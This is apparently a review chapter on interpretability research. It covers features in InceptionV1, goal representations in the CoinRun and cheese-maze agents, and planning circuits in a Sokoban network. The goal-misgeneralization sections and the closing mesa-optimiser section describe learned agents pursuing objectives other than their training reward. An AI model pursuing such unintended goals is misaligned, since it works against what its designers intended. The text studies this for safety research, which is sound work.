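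These figures are the team's own estimates, and the standard varied. The team studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes. They expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. They thought the main idea of a family was easy to see at a glance but the details took a long time to get right, which suggests that many of the 3,000 labels were fairly good first guesses.

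Even in the fifth layer, some neurons were hard to describe. A few seemed to be early steps towards detecting particular animal parts but also responded to much else. Deeper in the network, one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualisation for this neuron produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but nothing that cats and cars have in common. The researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

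Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. The network also seems to learn this mixing, rather than merely failing to separate the meanings. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Superposition would explain this, since dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place.

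### Sparse features in the same network

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's activity, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of a feature and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. This is nearly the same as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but it describes the activity of neurons instead of patches of an image.

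The ten curve neurons left gaps at orientations that none of them preferred. Gorton found additional curve features that filled several of these gaps. No single neuron represented these features, so the original study could not have found them by examining neurons one at a time.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: two ordinary curve features and one that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the third was an artefact of the method. The list of features therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presented these findings as examples in a very early report and did not systematically test how often the method succeeds.

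*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses a related method to address the worry that people sorted the neurons into families by eye. It trained an auxiliary network on InceptionV1's responses to 16 rotations of each image and their mirror images. The resulting features fell into clusters that largely matched the families from 2020. The method also found that a curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature does so after half a turn, as expected from their geometry.

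### Can feature visualisations mislead?

Much of the work on InceptionV1 used feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned whether this method explains how a network processes real photographs. They reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should excite many of the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. They scaled the similarity in neuron activity so that 1 is typical for two photographs of the same category and 0 is typical for photographs of different categories, such as a cat and a pizza. Through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, visualisations scored around 0 when compared with photographs of their own category, and the score rose only in the last third.

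Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a neuron's most extreme images can predict its response to other images. Suppose a neuron's activity ranges from 0 to 1, and we know only which image gives 0 and which gives 1. If we guess ½ for every other image, we will never be wrong by more than ½, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error unless we already know a lot about the neuron. Two neurons could share the same extreme images, yet one might respond at 0.9 to a photograph of a clock and the other at 0.1. The researchers also altered networks so that their visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while their classifications hardly changed.

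This is a serious objection to relying on visualisations alone, but it weakens the case for curve detectors much less. Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs, drawings and weights, and a neuron that responded to something else would have had to look like a curve detector in all of these tests. The overview of the early layers compares visualisations to variable names in a program, because they help people remember what a neuron does but don't describe it completely. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualisations to explore and then checking the results with other methods. Their similarity test concerned neurons in the last layer, so the result may not apply equally to curve detectors in the fifth.

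*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visualisations help people predict how units in InceptionV1 respond to images. Participants saw examples of images that strongly excite or suppress a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were visualisations, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were ordinary photographs, a simpler method, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster.

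The same experiment gives some evidence on whether researchers show only their best units. Participants did slightly better on units that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. That is reassuring, though the main experiment had only ten participants and could have missed a small difference. The task was also easy, because one of the two photographs excited the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. The results therefore don't show whether a label is right about photographs that excite the unit moderately.

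A label can also be too broad because the researcher stopped looking too soon. One neuron in the layer after the curve detectors seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. "Curve detector" would have been a plausible label, but it would have predicted the wrong response to many curves that aren't rims.

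### The case against starting from neurons

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues more broadly that researchers should not try to explain large networks from their neurons and circuits upwards. It treats a large network as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also tends to omit unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

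The AI Frontiers commentary supports this with several disappointing results. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same result after researchers had randomised layers of the network. One neuron in a language model seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on a different set of sentences. Researchers took months to find the components for one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The commentary concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons.

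The curve circuit is a partial counterexample to the argument about length. Its 50,000 weights have a short description because most of them repeat the same few patterns at different angles. But the hand-built version lost some of the original's tolerance for colour and texture, the kind of detail a short description is likely to lose, according to the commentary. Other circuits may have less symmetry and so be harder to describe briefly.

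The commentary's verdict of almost no returns seems too harsh for vision. According to the commentary, visualisations look strange unless researchers select them carefully, as a picture from Borowski and colleagues' paper illustrates. Yet participants in that study predicted the network's behaviour well, even for randomly chosen units. The recommended alternative is also less new than it sounds, since *Zoom In* already defined features as directions across many neurons. The commentary's doubts about usefulness are better supported. Knowing how a network detects curves doesn't show that the same effort would make a large language model safer, and months of work on ten neurons is discouragingly slow.

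### Vision networks in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, much of the attention had moved to language models. Olah gave a keynote that year at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, and asked the audience to help explain these models. A neuroscientist who attended wrote in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that visual features were probably the easiest to interpret, because pictures can make sense without much extra effort.

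Some researchers now study the connections a network needs to recognize a whole category, rather than single features. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their parts. Others have applied the methods to models of the brain's visual neurons. According to ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work*, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton started with a 60-million-parameter network that predicts how visual neurons respond, then reduced it to about 10,000 parameters per neuron, small enough to study how the model produces a neuron's preferences.

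It is still unclear how much the success with InceptionV1 depends on the network's task. The team found curve detectors in several other image classifiers but called this evidence anecdotal. In his slides, Olah also mentions networks that learned to play Atari games from rewards, and most of those networks seemed to lack features that people could easily name.

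## Looking for the goal in maze and coin-collecting agents

A network that plays a video game has to act on what it sees, so researchers can study which objects it detects and which of them it is trying to reach. They have done this in two small games, one with a coin and one with a piece of cheese. They found it fairly easy to identify the objects a network detects, but much harder to identify its goal.

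*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, the coin game. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program generates the levels at random, so a network that trains on many of them can't rely on memorising a few.

### Features for coins, saws and enemies

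In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it tends to lead to reward. The network has no memory and receives one frame of the game at a time. One output, the actor, gives a probability for each possible action. Another, the critic, estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge actions, but only the actor's output controls the character.

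In the third of five convolutional layers, the team found directions of activity that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies, walls and the ends of platforms. Feature visualisation, so useful for InceptionV1, produced only clouds of colour here, so they looked at the game frames that excited each direction most. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate. If $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $F$ is the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activity $\mathbf{a}$ into an estimate, the contribution is

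$$c_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha\,\mathbf{a})\, d\alpha.$$

This measures how sensitive the estimate is to the feature as all the layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the one the network would give if that activity were zero. Coins usually raised the estimate, and enemies and saws usually lowered it.

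The method also explained some of the critic's mistakes. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. As a stronger test, the team edited the weights to remove the saw feature. The agent then died on saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. The edit was only partly successful. When the saws were invisible, the unedited agent failed on 32% of levels, so the network evidently had other ways of detecting them.

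Features were easier to interpret in networks trained on more levels. Two researchers rated how consistently each network's features responded to the same objects and whether the features' contributions made sense. On average, they judged 13 to 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 1,000 levels or fewer, 68% for 10,000 levels and 84% for 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network trained on few levels can memorise them without learning a general saw detector. They call this hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen.

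Only one layer was this clear. Later layers, closer to the choice of action, seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways the team found hard to decipher.

### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of these coins were probably on its path, and its small advantage over the baseline may reflect better dodging.

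A coin feature is no guarantee against this, because in training the coin and the wall at the end of the level always appeared together. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. Hilton and colleagues noted that the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. It could equally ignore the coin:

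| Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Total in training | Total for a coin in mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three critics would do equally well in training, so the reward can't determine which one the network learns. Measuring the contributions could distinguish them, but this would still describe only the critic, not the actor, which produces the agent's behaviour.

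Langosco and colleagues found that this difference matters in an agent meant to reach a coin. In 950 images from various stages of a level, adding a coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimate, which was highest next to the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. The actor had learned to go right rather than to seek the critic's highest estimate, which would have made it stop at the wall.

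Hilton and colleagues studied a different network and a slightly different version of the game, so their agent might have treated a moved coin differently. But nothing in its training would have taught it to prefer the coin over the end of the level. Even the false coin that raised its estimate was next to a wall.

More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more often when just 2% of their training levels had coins in random places. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and their agent collected coins anywhere. But this fix requires the designer to know which two things to separate, and coins and walls are an unusually easy pair to notice.

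### Object, wanted object and disposition

Three things are easy to confuse in these agents:

- **Representing an object.** Some activity varies with whether a coin is present, or where it is. The agent may do nothing about it.
- **Representing an object as wanted.** Some further activity marks the coin as the target. Changing this activity changes what the agent pursues, while its representation of the coin stays the same.
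- **Having a disposition to approach.** The connections turn what the agent sees directly into movement. No separate activity stands for a target.

Suppose an agent at a fork has a coin on its left and a gem on its right, and goes left whenever $m_{\text{coin}} > m_{\text{gem}}$. If the agent represents objects as wanted, these two numbers are activations that something inside the agent can change, perhaps once it has enough coins. If it only has a disposition, the numbers are fixed in its connection weights, and changing them takes further training. Both kinds of agent behave identically at this fork. The CoinRun actor may be even simpler, since a tendency to press "right" doesn't require a target.

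Psychologists separate goals from habits with a devaluation test, which Abel and Ho (2026) describe in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. An experimenter makes a rewarding outcome unrewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old place was acting on a goal combined with knowledge of the world, while a rat that keeps going there was acting from habit.

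This test is hard to apply to the game agents. An agent with fixed weights and no memory can't learn during play that coins have become worthless. A researcher could retrain it, but that would change its dispositions too. The alternative is to intervene on its internal activity, as researchers did with the fly's goal cells. The cheese maze is a good place to try this.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

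Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

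Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple statistical model reached 82.4% accuracy by using the cheese's distance from the corner and its distance from the fork, both along the path and in a straight line. It is surprising that the straight-line distance helped, because an agent that only wanted a short route would ignore it. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But removing this variable lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the evidence for their inference is weak.

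A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, but they probably carry other information too, because otherwise the second figure should be close to zero.

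The team could also redirect the agent by hand. They set a single activity in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over many targets, they removed the cheese and calculated

$$P = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at step $i$ of the shortest path to the target. Averaged over all the squares in mazes of 13 by 13, $P$ was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

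These numbers are probabilities per move, not success rates. If each of ten moves had a probability of 0.695, the agent would make all ten without a mistake in less than 3% of attempts, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

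### Did the edits change what the agent wanted?

Editing these channels might have changed the agent's target or made the agent respond as if it saw cheese somewhere else. A second experiment favours the latter explanation. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

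If the vector represented how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly, unless that drive was already at its maximum. If it represents cheese at a certain place, adding it would give the network little new information, because the cheese is already there. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and a general drive to pursue cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.

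The 11 channels probably represent an object's location, which later layers tend to steer the agent towards. When the agent is heading for the cheese, the channels still count as a goal representation on the definition used here, because they represent the place it is going to and changing them changes its path. But they stay active when the agent ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, so they can't be what determines which of the two it goes to.

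The top-right corner might offer better evidence of a goal. Mini and colleagues made another vector by comparing the original maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top right. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and they suggest that it raises the priority of going there. It might instead just make the network respond as if a path were open. Subtracting the vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner, which the first explanation doesn't easily account for.

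The cheese agent passes the decoding test and partly passes the intervention test. Mini and colleagues didn't trace how later layers turn a marked square into a series of moves. Researchers have taken that question further with Sokoban.

### Predicting goals without finding them

One way to avoid these difficulties is to predict an agent's goals from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and others then trained on a second. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

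The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during it.

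Brown and Young predicted the scores from the training itself by giving each colour and shape a value and adding the values to get an object's score. In their model, training on a goal raises its score to a fixed level by changing only the values of its own features. Suppose that level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already has a score of 1, so "black" and "cross" each gain ½ to bring it to 2. The agent ends with 1 for red, 1½ for cross and ½ for black. An agent trained only on the black cross would have 1 for black and 1 for cross.

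This small example reproduces three patterns in the real agents. The old value for red persists, the repeated feature becomes stronger, and the new feature gains less as a result. In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

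This approach does well on the prediction test but doesn't attempt the other three. The model has ten changing values, while each network has 4.8 million parameters, and nobody has shown that anything in the networks corresponds to those values. The findings may also depend on the details of the training. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem.

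Another approach is to train a network to predict the reward itself. Filan (2024) did this for CoinRun in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, as a model of what might motivate an agent. The networks made few errors on ordinary frames. But when a program adjusted one pair of frames until they were almost entirely random-looking pixels, a network predicted a reward of 1,401, whereas a coin is worth 10 in Langosco and colleagues' version of the game. Interpretability tools exposed such failures but didn't clearly show what the networks were computing, so even a network trained only to predict reward can be hard to interpret.

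Language models can also act as game agents, which lets researchers state the goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a grid written out as text. Nonlinear probes could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The key attracted the model even though it wasn't part of the assigned goal, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games and stories the model learned from.

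### Does a goal have to be somewhere?

Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in general. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by how well its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is maximising a given quantity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities, so a weak model can still score highly if it uses the abilities it has. The first measure would have trouble telling which goal the CoinRun agent is pursuing on its training levels, where "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behaviour. The second measures how fully a model pursues the task it is given and doesn't look for other goals.

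Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, expect strongly goal-directed agents to have distinctive internal features of reward maximisation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) dispute this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal in quite different ways, so a probe may find no common sign of that goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

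That experiment is weak evidence about game agents because its networks were simple classifiers of artificial data and its probe read raw weights, whereas Mini and colleagues found the cheese's location in the network's activity. But the general argument fits the cheese maze fairly well. Eleven channels tracked the cheese, other parts of the network apparently did too, and the agent's tendency to head for the corner was at least partly separate. Mini and colleagues describe the agent's goals as "redundant, distributed".

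Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the environment partly defines a goal. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, an observer can correctly say the mouse is looking for cheese, although nothing in its head distinguishes cheese from a lemon. The CoinRun agent is a more extreme case. Running right led to coins only because the designers put them there, and a complete description of the actor's circuits might include nothing about coins.

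## A planning algorithm in a Sokoban network, and partial evidence from chess

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves through a warehouse one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. She can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often block the way for the others. The game is therefore useful for studying how a network gets from a marked destination to a series of moves, which remained unexplained in the cheese agent.

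*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that most of this research uses, DRC(3,3), short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". This convolutional recurrent network carries its activity over from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square of the board. Guez and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board. They gave it neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for trying out moves in advance.

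The trained network behaved as if it planned. It solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, and its performance fell by only 3.5% when a level had seven boxes. It also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. More time with an unchanged picture wouldn't help a network that had learned a fixed response to each picture. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such behaviour, so their results left open what happened inside the network.

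Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network also uses extra steps to gain time for planning. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty, it replaced much of its circling with waiting.

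### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the network would plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

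The simplest probes predicted what would happen at a square from only the 32 activations that one layer had there. They did far better than probes that read the picture of the level instead, and adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. So the network stores what will happen at a square in the activations for that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

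The arrows also changed as the network ran. Several routes at a time grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a short, impassable route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, a standard technique that explores from the start and the goal at once. Their evidence for these route changes consists of selected examples, but they also showed that the arrows predicted the agent's later moves better after each extra round of computation.

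To test whether the network uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the activity $\mathbf{g}$ at certain squares to

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the list of weights that the probe uses to recognise answer $k$. They added "never" on the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Vectors of the same size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The edits did much to block the short route, but they supplied only the first arrow of the long one, and the network had to work out the rest.

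These levels were handmade and fairly simple. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe could predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. When they edited the direction of a box, the network pushed it as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. Many edits failed because the network would not push a box somewhere it would get stuck.

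### A plan written in the channels

The next step was to find out how the network produces these arrows. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the network from 2024 and found that they could read the plan without a probe:

| Type of channel | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
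| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | nothing the researchers could identify |

They call the first three types path channels. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches the square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps about 10 to 50 ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel then stores the second push until the first is over. (The spacetime attractor proposed for the prefrontal cortex has separate neurons for every delay.)

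Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%. The path channels carry most of the long-term plan, though the others also help.

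They also edited the channels directly and counted how often the agent took a different action that matched the edit:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box direction, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent direction, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The improvement is large for the agent but within the margin of error for boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but those channels come just before the network's output, so we learn little about planning from editing them.

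### How the network builds a path

The weights from one channel to another form a small grid, called a kernel, which here covers three squares by three. Once the channels had labels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the kernels as rules for drawing a path. For "box right" activity along one row of the board, a simplified version of these rules is

$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = k\,R(x) + a\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) + S(x) - w\,C(x).$$

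$R(x)$ is the present activity at position $x$, and $S(x)$ is a signal from the picture. $C(x)$ is the activity of the channels for competing directions at the same square. The numbers $k$, $a$, $b$ and $w$ are positive weights. The formula leaves out turns and several details of the recurrent layers, but it contains the main steps:

1. **Starting.** The signal $S$ is positive near boxes and targets, so short pieces of path appear there.
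2. **Extending.** The term with $a$ copies "right" from one square to the next square on the right, which lengthens a path forward from a box. The term with $b$ copies it to the left, which lengthens a path backward from a target. Other, weaker kernels start a turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Because they are weaker, the network prefers to continue straight on.
3. **Stopping.** The signal $S$ is negative at walls and other places where a path should end.
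4. **Competing.** The term with $w$ lets a strong path in one direction suppress paths in other directions at the same square. This applies only to the short-term channels, so plans for later survive.

The extension kernels contain part of the rules of Sokoban: pushing a box right moves it one square right, and a box can't enter a wall. The network learned these rules from rewards alone.

### One box with two equally short routes

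Suppose a box has a target below it and to its right, with no obstacles in between. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length. Taufeeque and colleagues traced what the network does in such a level.

At first, the picture activates both "down" and "right" at the box's square, about equally strongly. It also activates "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, which are the last pushes of the two routes. The straight kernels then lengthen all four pieces, and the turning kernels join them at the two corners, so the network briefly represents both routes.

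The two directions also compete at the box's square. In the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, and this breaks the tie. The following toy version uses made-up weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 1.6\,D - 0.5\,R, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = 1.5\,R - 0.5\,D.$$

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
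| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0 |

The small initial difference grows because the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one, which then suppresses the stronger one less. The real network settled on a direction at the box's square by the end of the second step of the game. The extension kernels then carried this result along the board, strengthening the rest of the winning route.

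To check that competition was responsible, the researchers removed the kernels connecting "box down" and "box right". Both routes then stayed active.

### Dead ends and head starts

The same extension kernels let the network abandon a bad path. Negative activity at a wall spreads along the path one square at a time, until the path fades and an alternative can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the network's planning on a 20-by-20 board. Working backward from the target, the network reached a junction where the path could continue straight or turn. It continued straight, turned at a wall, and ran into a second wall. Negative activity then spread from the second wall back to the junction and weakened this path, and the network completed the path that turned at the junction instead. When the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a path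 straight through that wall.

They repeated this intervention in cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with negative activity. Forcing that square's activity to be positive kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative activity from competing directions, which may explain the difference.

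The account also predicts that the network prefers short routes only because they usually connect first, since nothing in the kernels measures the length of a path. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two nearly finished routes in its activity, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When both routes had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

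### How complete is the explanation?

The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. If the account is right, stronger kernels should carry a path further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's activity by a constant, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed. Their main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a network with a constant of 1.4 stuck in a loop on a board of that size, so the repair appears to work only within a narrow range.

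The researchers also trained four more networks from different random starting points. Using an automatic labelling method, they found short-term and long-term path channels and the same kind of extension kernels in all four, and competition between directions in most of them. These results are rougher than those for the first network, where the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the researchers' own.

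The Sokoban network therefore passes the decoding and intervention tests, and it largely passes the mechanism test because the researchers can identify the weights that start, extend, stop and select a path. It does fairly well on prediction, since their account correctly predicted the choice between the half-finished routes and the effect of stronger kernels. No other planning system described so far does as well on all four tests.

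Some of the planning is still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Sokoban levels are often hard because the boxes have to be pushed in the right order, so researchers understand how this network finds a route for a box better than how it solves a whole puzzle.

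### Has anyone found a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues also say that their network is a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Training optimises a network by adjusting its weights to increase reward, and a mesa-optimiser is a trained network that also does some optimising of its own when it runs. The worry is that it might optimise for something other than the reward. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned to go right, but a mesa-optimiser with the wrong goal could make elaborate plans to achieve that goal.

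The claim is supported by the fact that the network plans internally and that the strength of a path acts roughly like a measure of its value. Positive activity spreads from the targets and negative activity from the obstacles, and the network chooses the stronger path. This measure also differs from the reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. Path strength includes no such penalty, as the choice of the 13-square route showed. The mismatch is harmless, but it means that the network selects for something different from what training rewarded.

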